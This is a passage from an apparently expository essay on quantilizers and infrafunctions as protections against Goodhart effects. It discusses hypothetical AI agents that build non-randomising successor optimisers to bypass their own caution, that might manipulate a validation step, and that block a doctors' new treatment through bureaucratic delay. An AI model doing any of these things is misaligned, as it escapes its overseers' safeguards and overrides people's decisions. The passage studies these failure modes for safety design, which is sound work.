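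Suppose the agent chooses a whole policy once and then follows it. Some policies with high proxy scores lead it to build an unrestrained optimiser that does great harm. If these policies have total probability m under ν, and each is worth at least L points less than its proxy score, they contribute at least mL to the average error. If the average error is at most ε, then m is at most ε/L. With ε = 0.1 and L equal to a million points, m is at most one in ten million. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% makes any policy at most a hundred times as likely as it is under ν, so the probability that it builds such an optimiser is at most one in 100,000.

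Gillen adds that the agent can also choose its actions one at a time, as long as it samples each one from the quantilizer's distribution given the earlier ones. When the options are complete histories, the probability of the next action is

Q(next | past) = ν(next | past) · T(past, next) / T(past),

where T is the chance that ν, continuing from that point, produces a history in the top fraction. The cut-off for that fraction comes from all the histories that were possible at the start. The quantilizer therefore has to remember something about branches that didn't happen, much as Appel's agent does. If it forgot the cut-off and ranked the remaining continuations afresh at each step, it would be the assistant that quantilized ten paragraphs separately and made some answers ten billion times as likely as people do. A reply to Gillen asks whether quantilizing at each step would match an infrafunction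 over the whole episode, and leaves the matter open. The ten-paragraph example shows that the two can differ enormously.

### Successors without the same caution

Gillen also distinguishes between an agent keeping its goal and keeping its caution. He calls an agent reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that bypasses its own protection against Goodhart effects, for instance by building an optimiser that doesn't randomise. He expects agents to tackle difficult tasks by creating new optimisation procedures, which won't have the original's protection by default. Theorem 3 doesn't rule out such plans, because in the theorem building a successor is one more action, which the agent will take whenever the worst case over S looks good enough.

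He doubts that the error limit would hold for such actions. Policies that create optimisers may make up most of the highest-scoring region, because simple distributions over policies don't separate them from the rest. Suppose ν describes human engineers working on a hard task, who run a plain optimiser in one of every thousand attempts, and those attempts get the highest proxy scores. A quantilizer with q = 1% would run the optimiser one time in ten, and one with q = 0.1% would run it every time. If running it can turn out a million points worse than its proxy score, the average error under ν is at least 1,000, which rules out a limit of 0.1.

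The person who replied to Gillen first defended Appel, arguing that a quantilizer should be stable because it acts as if it believed the error limit. They then raised a counterexample, a reference distribution that always modifies the agent so that it stops being a quantilizer. Gillen agreed that the mistake in such a case is assuming the limit.

They then discussed which reference distribution might avoid this. The commenter suggested human behaviour through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers, so "stop being a quantilizer" isn't among the things they do, although "create a successor agent" could be. Gillen doubted that anyone could know a reference agent was safe without running it many times, which would mean sampling its most dangerous behaviour. He also thought that allowing only behaviour known to be safe would limit the agent's abilities too much.

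The commenter then supposed that people build quantilizing and plain successors equally often, and could see no reason for the agent to prefer the quantilizing kind. If the plain successor raises the proxy score more, the agent has a reason to prefer it. If each kind has a probability of 1% under ν and the plain kind ranks highest, a 1% quantilizer always builds the plain one.

Gillen thinks infrafunctions can help here if designers use them to store more than an average error. He suggests drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and policies, and letting the worst case become much worse once the agent crosses one. Simple boundaries might be learnable from a few examples, mostly of ordinary behaviour, or even from abstract descriptions. Suppose engineers often run optimisers, but this one would take control of a power grid. A penalty on unusual actions wouldn't prevent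 this, because pressing "run" is an ordinary action. A low worst case for the unfamiliar state of the grid applies whether the agent causes that state directly or through a successor. The agent randomises because of a worst-case calculation, so if it evaluates successors in the same way, it would build successors that randomise too.

A realistic agent can't work out the consequences of every policy before it acts, so Gillen wants a method that does little more than the minimum computation needed for the next few actions. An infrafunction over states lets the agent evaluate a particular successor when the possibility arises. Gillen thinks an infrafunction defined only over policies saves no computation, because proving the error limit already required calculating the consequences of most policies.

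In comments on his own proposal, Gillen lists reflective stability as an advantage. The agent carries out a plan only if the plan passes a validation step, and otherwise shuts down. The agent knows it could manipulate the validation, but Gillen says the conditional form of its goal removes the incentive to, just as a patient has no incentive to falsify a medical test whose result they need. A critic answered that patients want the truth because they already care about their health, and that an agent would value honest validation in the same way only if it already wanted what people want. Gillen replied that he constructs the goal to make that information valuable to the agent. In both Gillen's proposal and Appel's, stability depends on whether the agent's goal gives it a reason to keep the safeguard.

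### An incentive to prevent unfamiliar outcomes

Scoring histories has a disadvantage that Gillen thinks is unavoidable. If an unfamiliar state of the world has a low worst-case score no matter who brings it about, the agent has a reason to stop people from bringing it about. An infrafunction over the agent's own policies gives no such reason, unless stopping people would itself cross a boundary. He thinks this incentive follows from the protection against dangerous successors, because an agent that takes responsibility for what its successors cause will tend to take responsibility for all consequences.

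For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that doctors will try a new kind of treatment, and the agent's candidate utility functions assign the result values from −50 to 50. In the worst case, this possibility lowers expected utility by 5 points. If the agent can block the treatment with a bureaucratic delay that lowers utility by 1 point, its worst case improves by 4 points, so it causes the delay.

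Scoring improvements over the status quo, as in the example of happiness and beauty, removes the incentive in this case. If the status quo is the world in which the agent leaves the doctors alone, blocking them is an improvement of 4 points under the most pessimistic candidate but a loss of 6 under the most optimistic one. The smallest improvement is −6, which is worse than the 0 the agent gets by doing nothing, so it doesn't interfere. But it also wouldn't interfere if the treatment really were harmful, until the evidence ruled out enough of the optimistic candidates.
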